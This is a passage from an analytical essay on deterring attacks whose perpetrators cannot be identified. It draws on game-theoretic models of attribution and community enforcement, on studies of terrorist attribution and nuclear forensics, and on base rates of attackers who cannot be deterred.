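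A bad reputation can therefore also protect a country from retaliation. In the early 2000s, hackers stole army helicopter specifications and air force flight-planning software from American military networks, in a breach known as Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) explains that experts suspected the Chinese government, but that the hackers might have been Chinese civilians, or another country making China look responsible.

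### When better evidence backfires

It seems obvious that better evidence should strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues construct a counterexample with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. It recognises half of the Saudi attacks it notices and mistakes the other half for Israeli ones. Then it improves its detection so that it notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Their numbers imply the following steps:

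| | Certainty about Israel when the evidence points to Israel | Certainty about Saudi Arabia when the evidence points there | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old detection** | 76% | 100% | 43% |
| **New detection, same behaviour** | 76% | 38% | 43% |
| **Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can** | 62% | 56% | 60% |
| **Both attack whenever they can** | 67% | 50% | 67% |

Evidence against Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive, but once most of it comes from Israeli attacks, Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia no longer faces retaliation, so it attacks at every opportunity, and more of the attacks that appear Israeli are really Saudi. Iran's certainty about Israel then also falls below 75 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating altogether and suffers more attacks than before, even though it also detects more.

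A search for certainty can do similar damage even when there is only one possible attacker. Suppose American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When they see an apparent attack from North Korean servers without that code, they start to suspect a false alarm. In the paper's example, they find the code in a quarter of attacks and always retaliate when they do. But they retaliate after only a third of apparent attacks without the code, down from two thirds before they could recognise it. North Korea now attacks a third of the time, up from a quarter.

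In this model, the defender always benefits from reducing false alarms or from noticing more attacks whose source is clear. Noticing more attacks in general also always helps, provided that identification doesn't get worse. The defender can even gain by missing an attack that it would have noticed but not punished, because noticing it would only confuse the evidence against other suspects.

In the model, a more destructive way to retaliate also strengthens deterrence, while a milder one can weaken it. After an ambiguous attack, the defender is tempted to choose the milder response because a mistake would do less harm, and attackers anticipate this. Baliga and colleagues say this gives some support to the 2018 American nuclear posture, which allowed nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack. But their model leaves out what might follow if such retaliation became normal.

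### Deciding in advance

After an attack, deterrence has failed, and the defender only has to weigh the benefit of striking the attacker against the risk of striking someone innocent. Before an attack, it wants to threaten more retaliation than it will later want to carry out. It can partly commit itself to the threat by publishing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who ignore it, or by authorising officers to retaliate without asking civilian leaders.

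Baliga and colleagues find that the best commitment makes every attacker attack less, or at least no more. It doesn't mean retaliating more after every signal. In one example there is a strong signal and a weak one, and the weak signal is equally likely whether or not the attacker attacks. Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either signal, and the attacker uses every opportunity. The best policy is to retaliate three quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Punishing someone for a signal that his attack makes no more likely gives him no reason to hold back. The attacker then uses only half of his opportunities. (The paper gives a quarter, which doesn't follow from its own numbers, since half the time he stands to gain so much that no available threat would stop him.)

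The heaviest threats should not necessarily go to the most aggressive actors. The American cyber strategy of 2018 concentrated on Russia and China, but in the model a threat is most useful against an actor whose attacks are easy to attribute or who is already close to deciding against an attack.

Defenders can also signal that they are able to retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study the case where the attacker cannot verify these signals. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another the defender benefits by luring him into attacking more. A government might accept more intrusions into its computers for that benefit, but hardly more attacks by someone who can destroy its cities.

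### With no evidence at all

As a simplification, suppose that a victim of the capability knows someone has attacked it but has no useful evidence about who, and that *n* suspects are equally likely. Its belief in the guilt of any one of them is 1/*n*. If hitting the guilty one is worth 3 and hitting an innocent one costs 1, retaliating against a single suspect is worth

3 × 1/*n* − 1 × (*n* − 1)/*n* = (4 − *n*)/*n*.

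The expected value of retaliation is positive with three suspects, zero with four and negative with five. These values set the harm of hitting an innocent suspect low, given that retaliation might mean destroying a city. If that harm is 9 instead of 1, the expected value is negative even with two suspects.

Suppose the victim nevertheless commits itself to striking one suspect at random. With *n* suspects, the attacker's chance of punishment is 1/*n*. If the reprisal destroyed everything the target had, the attacker would expect to lose 10 per cent of what it had with ten suspects and 1 per cent with a hundred. Korhonen thought that losses in this range might be enough to deter. Most people would find random retaliation monstrous, which also makes it hard to believe that a government would carry it out.

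Real victims usually have some idea who attacked them, because they know who their enemies are. But without physical evidence, they would suspect the same few enemies after every attack. Those enemies would have less reason to hold back, since they would be suspected either way, and anyone else could attack and let them take the blame.

The victim could also use the same capability to retaliate anonymously. It would then have less to fear from hitting the wrong target, so it might act on weaker evidence. The reprisal would look to its target like an unprovoked attack by an unknown enemy, and the target might hit back at someone else. Baliga and colleagues suggest that such a chain could also stop, because a player who can't tell who attacked him may not retaliate against anyone.

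### How often investigators find the attacker

The best evidence that anonymity is hard to achieve comes from terrorism. Lieber and Press (2013), in *The Sham of All Fears*, asked whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation. No one has ever carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they studied conventional ones, more than 18,000 of them between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*.

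The perpetrators of deadlier attacks were known more often. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), they were known for 40 per cent of attacks that killed four or fewer people and 73 per cent of those that killed more than 100. They were also known for 36 of the 37 attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country.

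Lieber and Press argue that once the terrorists were known, their sponsor would be easy to identify. A government would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, and few groups have more than one sponsor. By their count, Pakistan was the only country that both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

They credit this record mainly to intercepted calls, informants, tips from allies and coercion, and think officials worry too much about gaps in laboratory methods. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that officials who complain publicly about those gaps undermine deterrence by making an anonymous attack look easier than it is.

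One reader of their summary suggested that a state might blame a rogue unit for the attack. Press replied by imagining a briefing in which an Iranian official proposes this to the country's supreme leader, trusting the Americans and Israelis to be merciful, and predicted that the official would be hanged.

Iran's behaviour fits the argument. Litwak notes in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that Iran could have given chemical or biological weapons to groups such as Hezbollah but has not. He takes this as a sign that Iran avoids risks and keeps these weapons under fairly central control.

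There are several reasons to discount the numbers:

- Thirty-seven attacks are a small sample. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent.
- Another reader asked how many of the attributions depended on the terrorists' own admissions. Many groups want credit for what they do, so their record may reveal little about an attacker who wants to stay hidden.
- Terrorists might steal the material, in which case tracing it would lead to the victim of a theft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers this more likely than a deliberate handover. Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, cites some 18 confirmed thefts or losses of plutonium or highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2007.
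- The supplier might be an individual. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, who finds the argument persuasive on the whole, gives the example of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

A more basic problem is that the list of suspects is short because nuclear weapons are scarce. If anyone could obtain the capability, investigators would have no sponsor to trace, and an attacker might not need accomplices who could identify them. The record of past terrorist attacks shows that attackers today should not count on staying anonymous, but it gives much less reason to expect that investigators could identify a lone attacker who made a weapon from household goods.

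Even powerful victims can take a long time to name their attacker. In December 2020, a security company discovered that hackers had been spreading malicious code through SolarWinds software since the spring, and the American government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service the following April. In 2022, Western governments took about eleven weeks to publicly blame Russia for disabling the Viasat satellite network on the day it invaded Ukraine. Explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in 2024 without charging anyone, and Italian police arrested a Ukrainian suspect at Germany's request only in August 2025. A government may be privately sure who attacked it long before it makes an accusation, but it needs evidence that will convince its allies before it can retaliate with their support.

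Technology may also make attribution harder. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet think that an aggressor today could not expect to get away with a nuclear attack on the United States, because satellites detect launches and laboratories can analyse the debris. They warn that AI might lead to weapons that are much harder to trace, such as diseases that take a long time to appear, or might produce disinformation that hides the attacker. They don't estimate how likely this is.

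### Punishing hosts and suppliers

A victim that can't find the attacker may still be able to find someone who helped him, knowingly or not. Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal by the security experts Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. This would give an innocent government a reason to police its own networks. But an attacker could also get another government punished by making an attack appear to come from its territory. The teenagers behind Solar Sunrise would have brought retaliation on Abu Dhabi this way.

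The equivalent for nuclear weapons is a "negligence doctrine". *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) argues that if terrorists set off a bomb and are out of reach, the United States should retaliate against the state whose material they used, even if that state had only failed to guard it. The idea draws support from a comparison with American law, under which someone who hands a gun to a person he knows to be reckless can be liable for the harm that follows.

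Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, thinks the doctrine would make an attack more likely. A government that expects punishment for losing a bomb has a reason to hide the loss, just when other countries could help find it. It will also be less willing to accept help securing its weapons beforehand, or to help prevent a second explosion after the first. Levi considers the threat that Russia and Pakistan already faced from their own terrorists a better incentive to guard their stocks than the prospect of American retaliation. Nobody would believe a threat to attack Russia over a theft. He would rule out retaliation in most such cases.

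He makes an exception for North Korea, which he thinks might deliberately sell nuclear material if it expected no punishment. He wants the United States to say that the president may retaliate against North Korea on compelling but imperfect evidence. He thinks the response should be firm but probably stop short of using nuclear weapons or overthrowing the government, so that North Korea's leaders still have a reason to help recover any other bombs they have sold. His proposal therefore depends on limiting the punishment, whereas a more destructive option always helps in the model of Baliga and colleagues. Their model doesn't include other bombs to recover or an enemy who can hit back after a reprisal.

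Both approaches depend on tracing the material to its origin. Nuclear forensics can sometimes do this by analyzing the material's composition. When a Moldovan lawyer tried to sell highly enriched uranium in 2011, analysts concluded that it very probably came from Russia, according to Global Security Review. The method works best with a library of samples from every country that makes such material.

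Decker (2011) discusses an arrangement in which states that guard their material to an agreed standard, and let others see that they do, would bear less blame if someone stole it. States that refused would make themselves suspects. This gives innocent states a much better incentive than the negligence doctrine does, because good behaviour reduces their risk. However, Decker notes that a state has a reason not to catalogue its material, since the catalogue could later be used as evidence against it.

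Forensics can at best identify where the nuclear material came from, and someone other than the supplier may have used it. Because of such uncertainties, *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) recommends that the United States improve its forensic methods but keep its declared policy ambiguous. With Bostrom's easy nukes, forensics could not identify even the source, since the glass and battery might come from any shop in the world.

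### Threatening everyone

A victim that can't narrow down the suspects could threaten to retaliate against all of them, which would guarantee that the attacker is punished. Suppose there are 100 other actors and each is sure that the rest will hold back. Each then expects to be safe unless it attacks, in which case it is certain to be punished, so the threat deters as strongly as perfect attribution would.

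The deterrent weakens quickly when the other actors are less reliable. Suppose each has an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, and a single attack brings the same punishment on everyone. An actor who holds back still faces a 63 per cent chance of punishment because one of the other 99 may attack, so attacking raises its risk by only 37 percentage points. If each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of attacking, the increase is less than one point, which leaves almost no deterrent.

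Collective punishment gives innocent actors a reason to watch and restrain each other. That might work in a village, but actors couldn't see their neighbours preparing an undetectable weapon. They would, however, know who was threatening to kill them for a stranger's crime, and might attack that actor first.

A policy of retaliating against every suspect also rewards anyone who wants the suspects dead. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* describes how American strategists in the 1950s worried about a "catalytic" attack, in which a third party provokes a nuclear war between two other powers. If the victim would hit every suspect anyway, the third party wouldn't have to forge any evidence.

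The threat is also hard to believe, because no sane government would want to carry it out. With the values used earlier, striking all 100 suspects is worth 3 for the guilty one and −99 for the innocent ones, a total of −96. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine" that would retaliate without anyone having to decide. A computer connected to sensors all over the United States would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

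Such a machine only has to detect an attack, not identify the attacker. Kahn granted that it would be frightening, persuasive and almost impossible to evade. He rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone.

It is hard to choose how many bombs should set off the machine. If the threshold is five, an attacker can use four without triggering it. A threshold of one lets a single accident or madman end the world. At that threshold, if 100 actors each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking every year despite the machine, one of them would probably set it off within the first year. Innocent actors would die even though they had not attacked, so their most urgent interest would be to find the machine and break it.

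## Cooperation over time among actors who cannot be told apart

A victim that can't identify its attacker has trouble threatening anyone in particular. But a population might still remain peaceful if everyone expected a single attack to leave them all worse off, including the attacker. Game theorists have studied this possibility in games that the same players repeat many times.

Repetition can sustain restraint, as a case with two players shows. In the prisoner's dilemma given at the start, each player gets 3 if both hold back, 4 for striking alone, and 2 if both strike. Suppose they face this choice every year, and each holds back until the other strikes, then strikes every year after that. A player who strikes first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If each year counts δ times as much as the year before, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 when δ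 is above one half. Reasonably patient players can therefore keep holding back, although striking would be dominant if they met only once.

Game theorists call the general version the *folk theorem*. As Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, rational players can cooperate in a group of any size if they are patient enough and know enough about each other's past behaviour. The theorem establishes only that cooperation is possible, and permanent war is also an equilibrium of the game above.

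The condition about past behaviour is the difficult one to meet here. Suppose a victim finds out who struck it only with probability *d*. The striker's expected later losses shrink to *d*δ/(1 − δ), or 9*d* if δ is 0.9, so restraint pays only if *d* is at least 11 per cent. If *d* is zero, restraint never pays, however patient the striker is. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct. But if no one can tell who used the capability, the attacker's label stays clean.

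### Punishment by contagion

Kandori also studied anonymous players, in a model that Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*. Each round, the players are randomly paired to play a prisoner's dilemma. They see what their partner does, but not who the partner is or what happens in other pairs. Everyone starts by cooperating. Anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners, who then do the same.

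At first the number of defectors roughly doubles each round. In a population of 1,000, defection would spread from one player to nearly two thirds of the players within ten rounds and to almost everyone within thirteen. The original defector soon meets people who defect in return, and if he is patient, he loses more from this than he gained by defecting.

Under contagion, anyone who had been struck with the capability would start striking strangers. This is horrible, but it gets around the attribution problem, because victims only have to know that they were struck, not by whom.

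Kandori's difficulty was getting victims to respond by defecting themselves. A player who has just met the first defector may prefer to go on cooperating, since this slows the spread of defection and keeps most partners cooperating for longer. Kandori ruled this out by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a great deal, but the loss has to become implausibly large as the population grows.

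Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) solved this with an occasional amnesty. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all go back to cooperating. A collapse of cooperation then does less harm, so victims have less reason to try to slow it down. Ellison proved that for patient players, some rate of amnesty keeps the punishment mild enough that victims will join in and severe enough to deter defection. Very patient players can do without the random number. The amnesties also let cooperation recover from isolated mistakes.

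Amnesties don't help against a player who always defects. Ellison warned that contagion would fail "if one player were 'crazy' and always played *D*", meaning defect. He also thought it fairly implausible to assume that everyone in a large population is rational. After each amnesty, the crazy player would set off the collapse again, and people who suspected that there were many such players would stop returning to cooperation. If each of 1,000 players has a 0.1 per cent chance of being crazy, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them is.

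Accidents cause trouble too. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, study a large population in which partnerships sometimes fail although both partners cooperated, and in which players can see each other's record of successes and failures. Suppose one partnership in nine fails by accident. If defecting against a cooperator pays 40 per cent more than cooperating with him, at most 90 per cent of the players can be cooperators. If it pays 50 per cent more, the limit is 75 per cent, and beyond that cooperation is impossible. (These figures assume that partners never settle for an outcome when another equilibrium would suit both of them better.)

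In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, cooperation deteriorates faster in a community than in a fixed partnership as accidents or temptation increase, because defection also spreads to innocent players. They conclude that community enforcement is best suited to low stakes, but the stakes of mass destruction are high.

### How an extra defector goes unnoticed

Sugaya and Wolitzky turned Ellison's worry into a theorem. They proved that in a large population rational players almost always defect, however patient they are, under four conditions:

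- **Anonymity.** A player's result depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action, so nobody can single out one player for reward or punishment.
- **Committed defectors.** Each player may turn out to be someone who always defects.
- **A smooth distribution.** For every number *n*, the probability that there are *n* committed defectors is close to the probability that there are *n* + 1.
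- **A pairwise dominant action.** Whenever one player defects and another does not, the defector does better by at least some fixed amount *c*, whatever everyone else does.

Anonymity in this sense is about payoffs. The theorem holds even if every player sees everything the others do, because knowing who defected doesn't help if the others can't treat that player differently.

The proof imagines a rational player who copies the committed defectors.

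1. If there are really 100 committed defectors, the other players now face exactly what they would face if there were 101 and nobody was copying.
2. Nobody knows the true number in advance. If players expect about 100 and each player's type is independent of the others', the actual number will often be ten higher or lower. Having 101 is then almost as likely as having 100, so the copying makes very little difference to what the others can expect to see. The copier therefore does nearly as well as the committed defectors do.
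3. In equilibrium copying can't pay, so committed defectors can't be doing much better than rational players.
4. But a defector gains at least *c* on a rational player each time the rational player cooperates. Rational players must therefore cooperate very rarely.

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how noticeable the copying is by Δ, the most that one extra defector can change the probability of any statement about the number of defectors. If players expect one committed defector on average in a large population, the chance that there are none is 1/e, or 37 per cent. A copier reduces that chance to zero, so Δ is 0.37. If they expect a larger number *n*, Δ is about 1/√(2π*n*), which is 0.04 when *n* is 100.

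When payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rational players can cooperate at most Δ(1 + *c*)/*c* of the time. Suppose that players are paired at random each round and that the payoffs are 10 for peace, 12 for a successful strike, 2 for a war that both sides start, and 0 for being struck. Striking then always yields 2 more than restraint. That is a sixth of the range from 0 to 12, so *c* is 1/6 and (1 + *c*)/*c* is 7.

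| Expected number of committed defectors | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | no limit |
| 10 | 0.13 | 88% of the time |
| 100 | 0.04 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 3% |

If the expected number of defectors stays the same, the exact size of a large population hardly matters. A hundred expected defectors have about the same effect among eight billion people as among a hundred thousand.

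Uncertainty about the number of committed defectors hides the copier. If everyone knew there were exactly 100, one more would be obvious and Δ would be 1. Δ is also close to 1 when there are almost certainly no committed defectors, so the theorem's conclusion does not follow for a few governments that know each other to be sane.

An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), suggests that a community might escape this problem by splitting into smaller groups, though it would lose some trade. This could work for merchants, who can refuse to deal with outsiders, but it would not stop outsiders from attacking.

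### When players can be told apart

In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023), the same economists let players reward or punish particular people. Cooperation still fails if defection is "population dominant", meaning that a defector always does better than the average player.

In one example, players choose each round whether to work for the common good or shirk, and they can also send each other money, including as payment for working. Someone who shirks and pays nobody still does better than average, so rational players copy him and hardly anyone works. If the players can fine a shirker against his will, they can leave him worse off than average, and rational players can then sustain work. Another solution is a rich paymaster whom everyone knows to be rational.

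Cooperation among patient players can survive a few committed defectors if the others can see what everyone does and can punish a defector with less harm to themselves than to the defector. Rational players then cooperate with each other and defect only against those committed to defecting.

None of these solutions works for the capability as defined. Nobody can fine an attacker without knowing who they are. Anyone who offered money for restraint would receive claims from everyone, including the attackers.

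Whether cooperation can last also depends on how many people benefit from each act. Suppose that helping a partner costs the helper *C*, gives the partner *B*, and gives every bystander *X*. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that refusing to help anyone is population dominant if *X* is greater than (*B* − *C*)/2. If *B* is 10 and *C* is 4, the limit is 3. Restraint from attack can also benefit bystanders, as when a strike would spread fallout. The more each actor's restraint protects everybody, the harder it is to exclude a defector from the benefit.

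Knowing who defected can help sustain cooperation even among players who rarely meet the same partner twice, provided they can talk. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), players recognise their partners, but some of them are committed defectors. If players can communicate only through their actions, each can pass on just one bit of information per round, and keeping track of *N* people takes on the order of *N* rounds. By then the threat of punishment is too distant to deter anyone. If they can talk before they act, they can exchange blacklists, and news reaches almost everyone in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of *N*. Blacklists would not help after a strike with the capability, because the players would not know whom to list.

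Players can also undermine the system by editing their own records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) shows that players who can erase entries almost never cooperate if they live long enough. Such a player can always show the next partner the same record as before, so his prospects never get worse. He will cooperate only if doing so improves them, and they can't improve forever. Suppose the gap between his best and worst possible results is four times what he loses by cooperating in one round, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. He then cooperates in at most 36 rounds on average, less than half a per cent of an expected life of 10,000 rounds.

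Players with medium-length lives can sometimes do a little better. In one of Pei's equilibria, newcomers cooperate until they earn a good entry, then defect for the rest of their lives.

An attack with this capability never appears on the attacker's record, so the attacker has nothing to erase. Holding back can't improve an actor's record either, because an actor who holds back looks the same as an attacker nobody has traced.

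### Whether the theorem covers the capability

Sugaya and Wolitzky wrote about cartels and public goods, not weapons. We can only infer from their theorem's conditions whether it applies to strikes with the capability, and overall it fits poorly.

The main obstacle to cooperation is pairwise dominance, which means that a striker does better than an abstainer whatever the others do. That holds in the example behind the table, where a successful strike is worth more than peace. But most actors probably face a stag hunt, in which peace is worth more. If a successful strike is worth 8 and peace 10, and players are paired at random, an abstainer does better than a striker until half of the others strike. As long as most people hold back, those who always strike do worse than everyone else, so rational players have no reason to copy them. They could still do enormous damage, and fear of them could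 lead others to strike first.

The answer changes if a single strike ruins everyone except the striker. The striker then gets 8 and the abstainers get 0, so striking is pairwise dominant even though everyone, including the striker, would have preferred peace. If players also expected a fair number of committed strikers, the theorem would apply, and rational players would strike mainly because someone else probably would.

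The theorem may be more relevant to secretly *acquiring* the capability. If having it were slightly better than not having it whatever others do, which is doubtful, rational players would be tempted to copy those determined to have it, and an extra secret owner would go unnoticed. But when the advantage is slight, the theorem limits abstention only weakly. If *c* is 0.01, it sets no limit until the expected number of determined owners passes about 1,600. Even with 10,000 such owners, rational players could still abstain up to 40 per cent of the time.

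### When a strike removes players

The folk theorem also assumes that everyone stays in the game, as UC3nomics points out in *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, an article about bankruptcy. A destructive strike can remove its victim for good. That would interrupt contagion, which relies on the victim to pass the punishment on, so survivors elsewhere would have to start punishing when they heard the news. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) argues that when actions can force players out permanently, the game may end long before anyone has had time to build a reputation.

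Deaths also break a condition of Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem. The theorem allows payoffs to depend on past events, but only if defectors still do better than cooperators after every possible history. An attacker who dies does not do better than someone who abstains and survives, so the theorem can't be used to prove that restraint must fail in such a world.

Games in which players can be eliminated give mixed results. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studies firms that can go bankrupt in a price war and never return. Under some conditions, including that no new firms can enter, patient firms always start a price war immediately and continue it until at most one is left. Patience supports cooperation in ordinary repeated games but undermines it here, presumably because a patient firm cares more about a long monopoly than about the cost of winning it. Sandroni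 and Urgun (2018), in *When to Confront*, find that patience can also lead to immediate confrontation in conflicts such as divorce and litigation, because each side wants to act before the other can choose its moment.

Kehagias (2024) reaches a less pessimistic result in *On the Nash equilibria of a simple discounted duel*. Two duellists may shoot at each other every turn, and each earns one point for every turn he stays alive but nothing for killing. Constant shooting by both is an equilibrium, but there are also cooperative equilibria. A duellist whom nobody shoots at already has the best possible result, so he can't gain by killing his opponent.

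Much of the difference between these games seems to come from what the survivor gains. Wiseman's last firm wins a monopoly, while the surviving duellist only keeps what he had. A state with one great rival is more like the firm, and an actor with no use for anyone else's territory is more like the duellist. Wiseman also finds that the possibility of new firms entering the market may help firms collude, and entry would be easy if anyone could obtain the capability.

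Unequal strength protects some players in elimination games. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* explains that in a three-player duel, or "truel", the weakest player sometimes has the best chance of surviving because the two stronger ones shoot at each other first. Nobody has this protection if everyone can kill anyone with one shot.

Killing can also make the killer easier to identify, because it reduces the number of suspects. If only three actors have the capability and one kills another, the third knows who did it. If there are ten, each innocent survivor has eight suspects after the first death, and each further death removes another. With a million, one death barely changes the number of suspects.

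## Actors who cannot be deterred, and the surveillance needed to stop them

Threats and repeated dealings can restrain only people who care what happens to them afterwards, so they will not stop someone who would attack even if he knew the police would catch him. Such people are the committed defectors discussed earlier, who give rational players a reason to stop cooperating. With a destructive enough weapon, they could also ruin the world by themselves.

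Bostrom argues that almost any act, however reckless or self-defeating, appeals to some small fraction of people. Someone might destroy a city out of ideological hatred, to avenge an injustice, or because of a delusion. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, and he expects the first attack to give others the idea.

Threats would normally deter some of the people he has in mind. An extortionist wants to live to spend the money, and someone who is merely curious may lose interest if the likely result is life in prison. But this capability leaves no trace of its user, so they have no reason to expect punishment. The police would have to stop them as well as the people nothing could deter.

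### The arithmetic of rare attackers

Suppose that each person able to use the capability has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, say one in a million, independently of everyone else. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) gives the chance that none of *E* such people attacks for *y* years as (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). The median wait for the first attack is then about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

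| People able to act | Chance of an attack within a year | Median wait for the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 1% | 69 years |
| **180,000** | 16% | just under 4 years |
| **1 million** | 63% | 8 months |
| **1 billion** | practically 100% | 6 hours |

The second row is Sotos's rough count of the people who had published at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques in eight years. He used it to estimate how many people might be able to exploit a dangerous discovery in biology, and he adds that far fewer were engineering organisms. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies the same formula to people who could fund an attack on civilisation. Even if an attack cost a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families could have afforded it. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of launching one each year, the median wait would be 251 years.

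Sotos also asks how rare attackers would have to be. If a million people had the means, keeping the risk of an attack to 1 per cent over ten years would require each person's chance of attacking to be less than one in a billion a year. He suspects that human nature makes this impossible.

These figures treat the rate as known, which makes a long peace look less likely than it is. If a million people are able to act and the rate is one in a million a year, the chance of ten years without an attack is about 1 in 22,000. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is the same, but the chance of ten quiet years is 50 per cent. Sotos says that spreading *P* around its average makes survival less likely. That is true when the spread comes from differences between people, but uncertainty about the average makes survival more likely.

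Better mental health care, or drawing people away from violent movements, might shrink the group, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is so small because we have very little idea how many attackers a catastrophe would take. A new weapon might let an average person kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, and he thinks each power of ten in that range is about equally likely.

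Suppose there are 8,000 people who cannot be deterred, and the number needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere between 8 and 8,000. That range spans three tenfold steps, each assumed equally likely to contain the number needed. Halving the group to 4,000 prevents the disaster only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so the chance of this is 0.3/3, or 10 per cent. If the range starts at 1 instead of 8, the chance falls below 8 per cent.

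But this ignores when the disaster happens. In Sotos's model, halving the rate doubles the median wait, from 69 years to 139 if 10,000 people are able to act. The extra 70 years could be very valuable if somebody used them to find a defence. Bostrom accepts that in the early years of a technology, when only specialists can use it, laboratories could gain time by screening the people they hire. Screening is far from perfect, though. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a government laboratory.

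### How many such people there are

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that wanted to kill on a vast scale. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near and that only his followers would survive it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. Members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, while Ryall, in the *South China Morning Post*, reports 14 deaths.

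Aum had also tried to make biological weapons. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls this the most extensive non-government programme of its kind yet discovered. It failed, but repeated failure did not deter the cult. CNAS (2011), an American think tank, announced a study of Aum based on interviews with its former leaders. Richard Danzig, who led it, compared dealing with such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers prove harmless but some are loaded.

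Aum fits the idea of the apocalyptic residual less well than its doctrine suggests. The Ministry of Justice says that Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent a police raid on the cult. If he was trying to stay out of prison, he cared very much what happened to him. The prospect of punishment seems to have brought the attack forward, so police who let dangerous people learn that they are about to act could prompt them to attack sooner.

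Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks it would probably have used them. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and meant to die, so no threat against them personally could have deterred them. But their leaders tried to stay alive and had political aims, such as driving American forces out of Saudi Arabia. Destroying civilisation would not have served those aims, though destroying an American city might have.

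Suicide attacks give a rough idea of how often people kill at the cost of their own lives. Bombers have carried out several thousand since the early 1980s. Five thousand attackers in 40 years would be 125 a year, or about one person in 50 million each year. If everyone alive today could use the capability, the same rate would mean about 160 attacks a year.

Airline pilots are a better test in one respect, because they all have the means to kill a hundred people or more. Pilots have probably crashed about half a dozen airliners on purpose since 1980, though investigators disagree about some of the cases. If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over that time, the rate is a little under one per million a year, close to the illustrative rate. Airlines also examine their pilots' health and watch their work, which they can't do for the general public.

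Drivers are much less likely to attack. More than a billion people could drive a car into a crowd, and even a hundred such attacks a year would be one for every ten million drivers.

These figures only approximate the share of people who would use such a capability. Most suicide bombers had an organisation behind them and a particular enemy in mind, and most suicidal pilots were probably indifferent to whether their passengers died. Far fewer people may want to kill millions of strangers, but some who do may have done nothing because they saw no way to succeed. An annual rate anywhere between one in a million and one in a hundred million seems defensible to me on this evidence. With eight billion people able to act, even the lower rate would mean 80 attacks a year.

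### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he says that many people in technology believe this, but that he has never seen a data series showing it. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend and found no strong one. By Sandberg's calculation, a nuclear weapon is about as lethal per dollar as an assault rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

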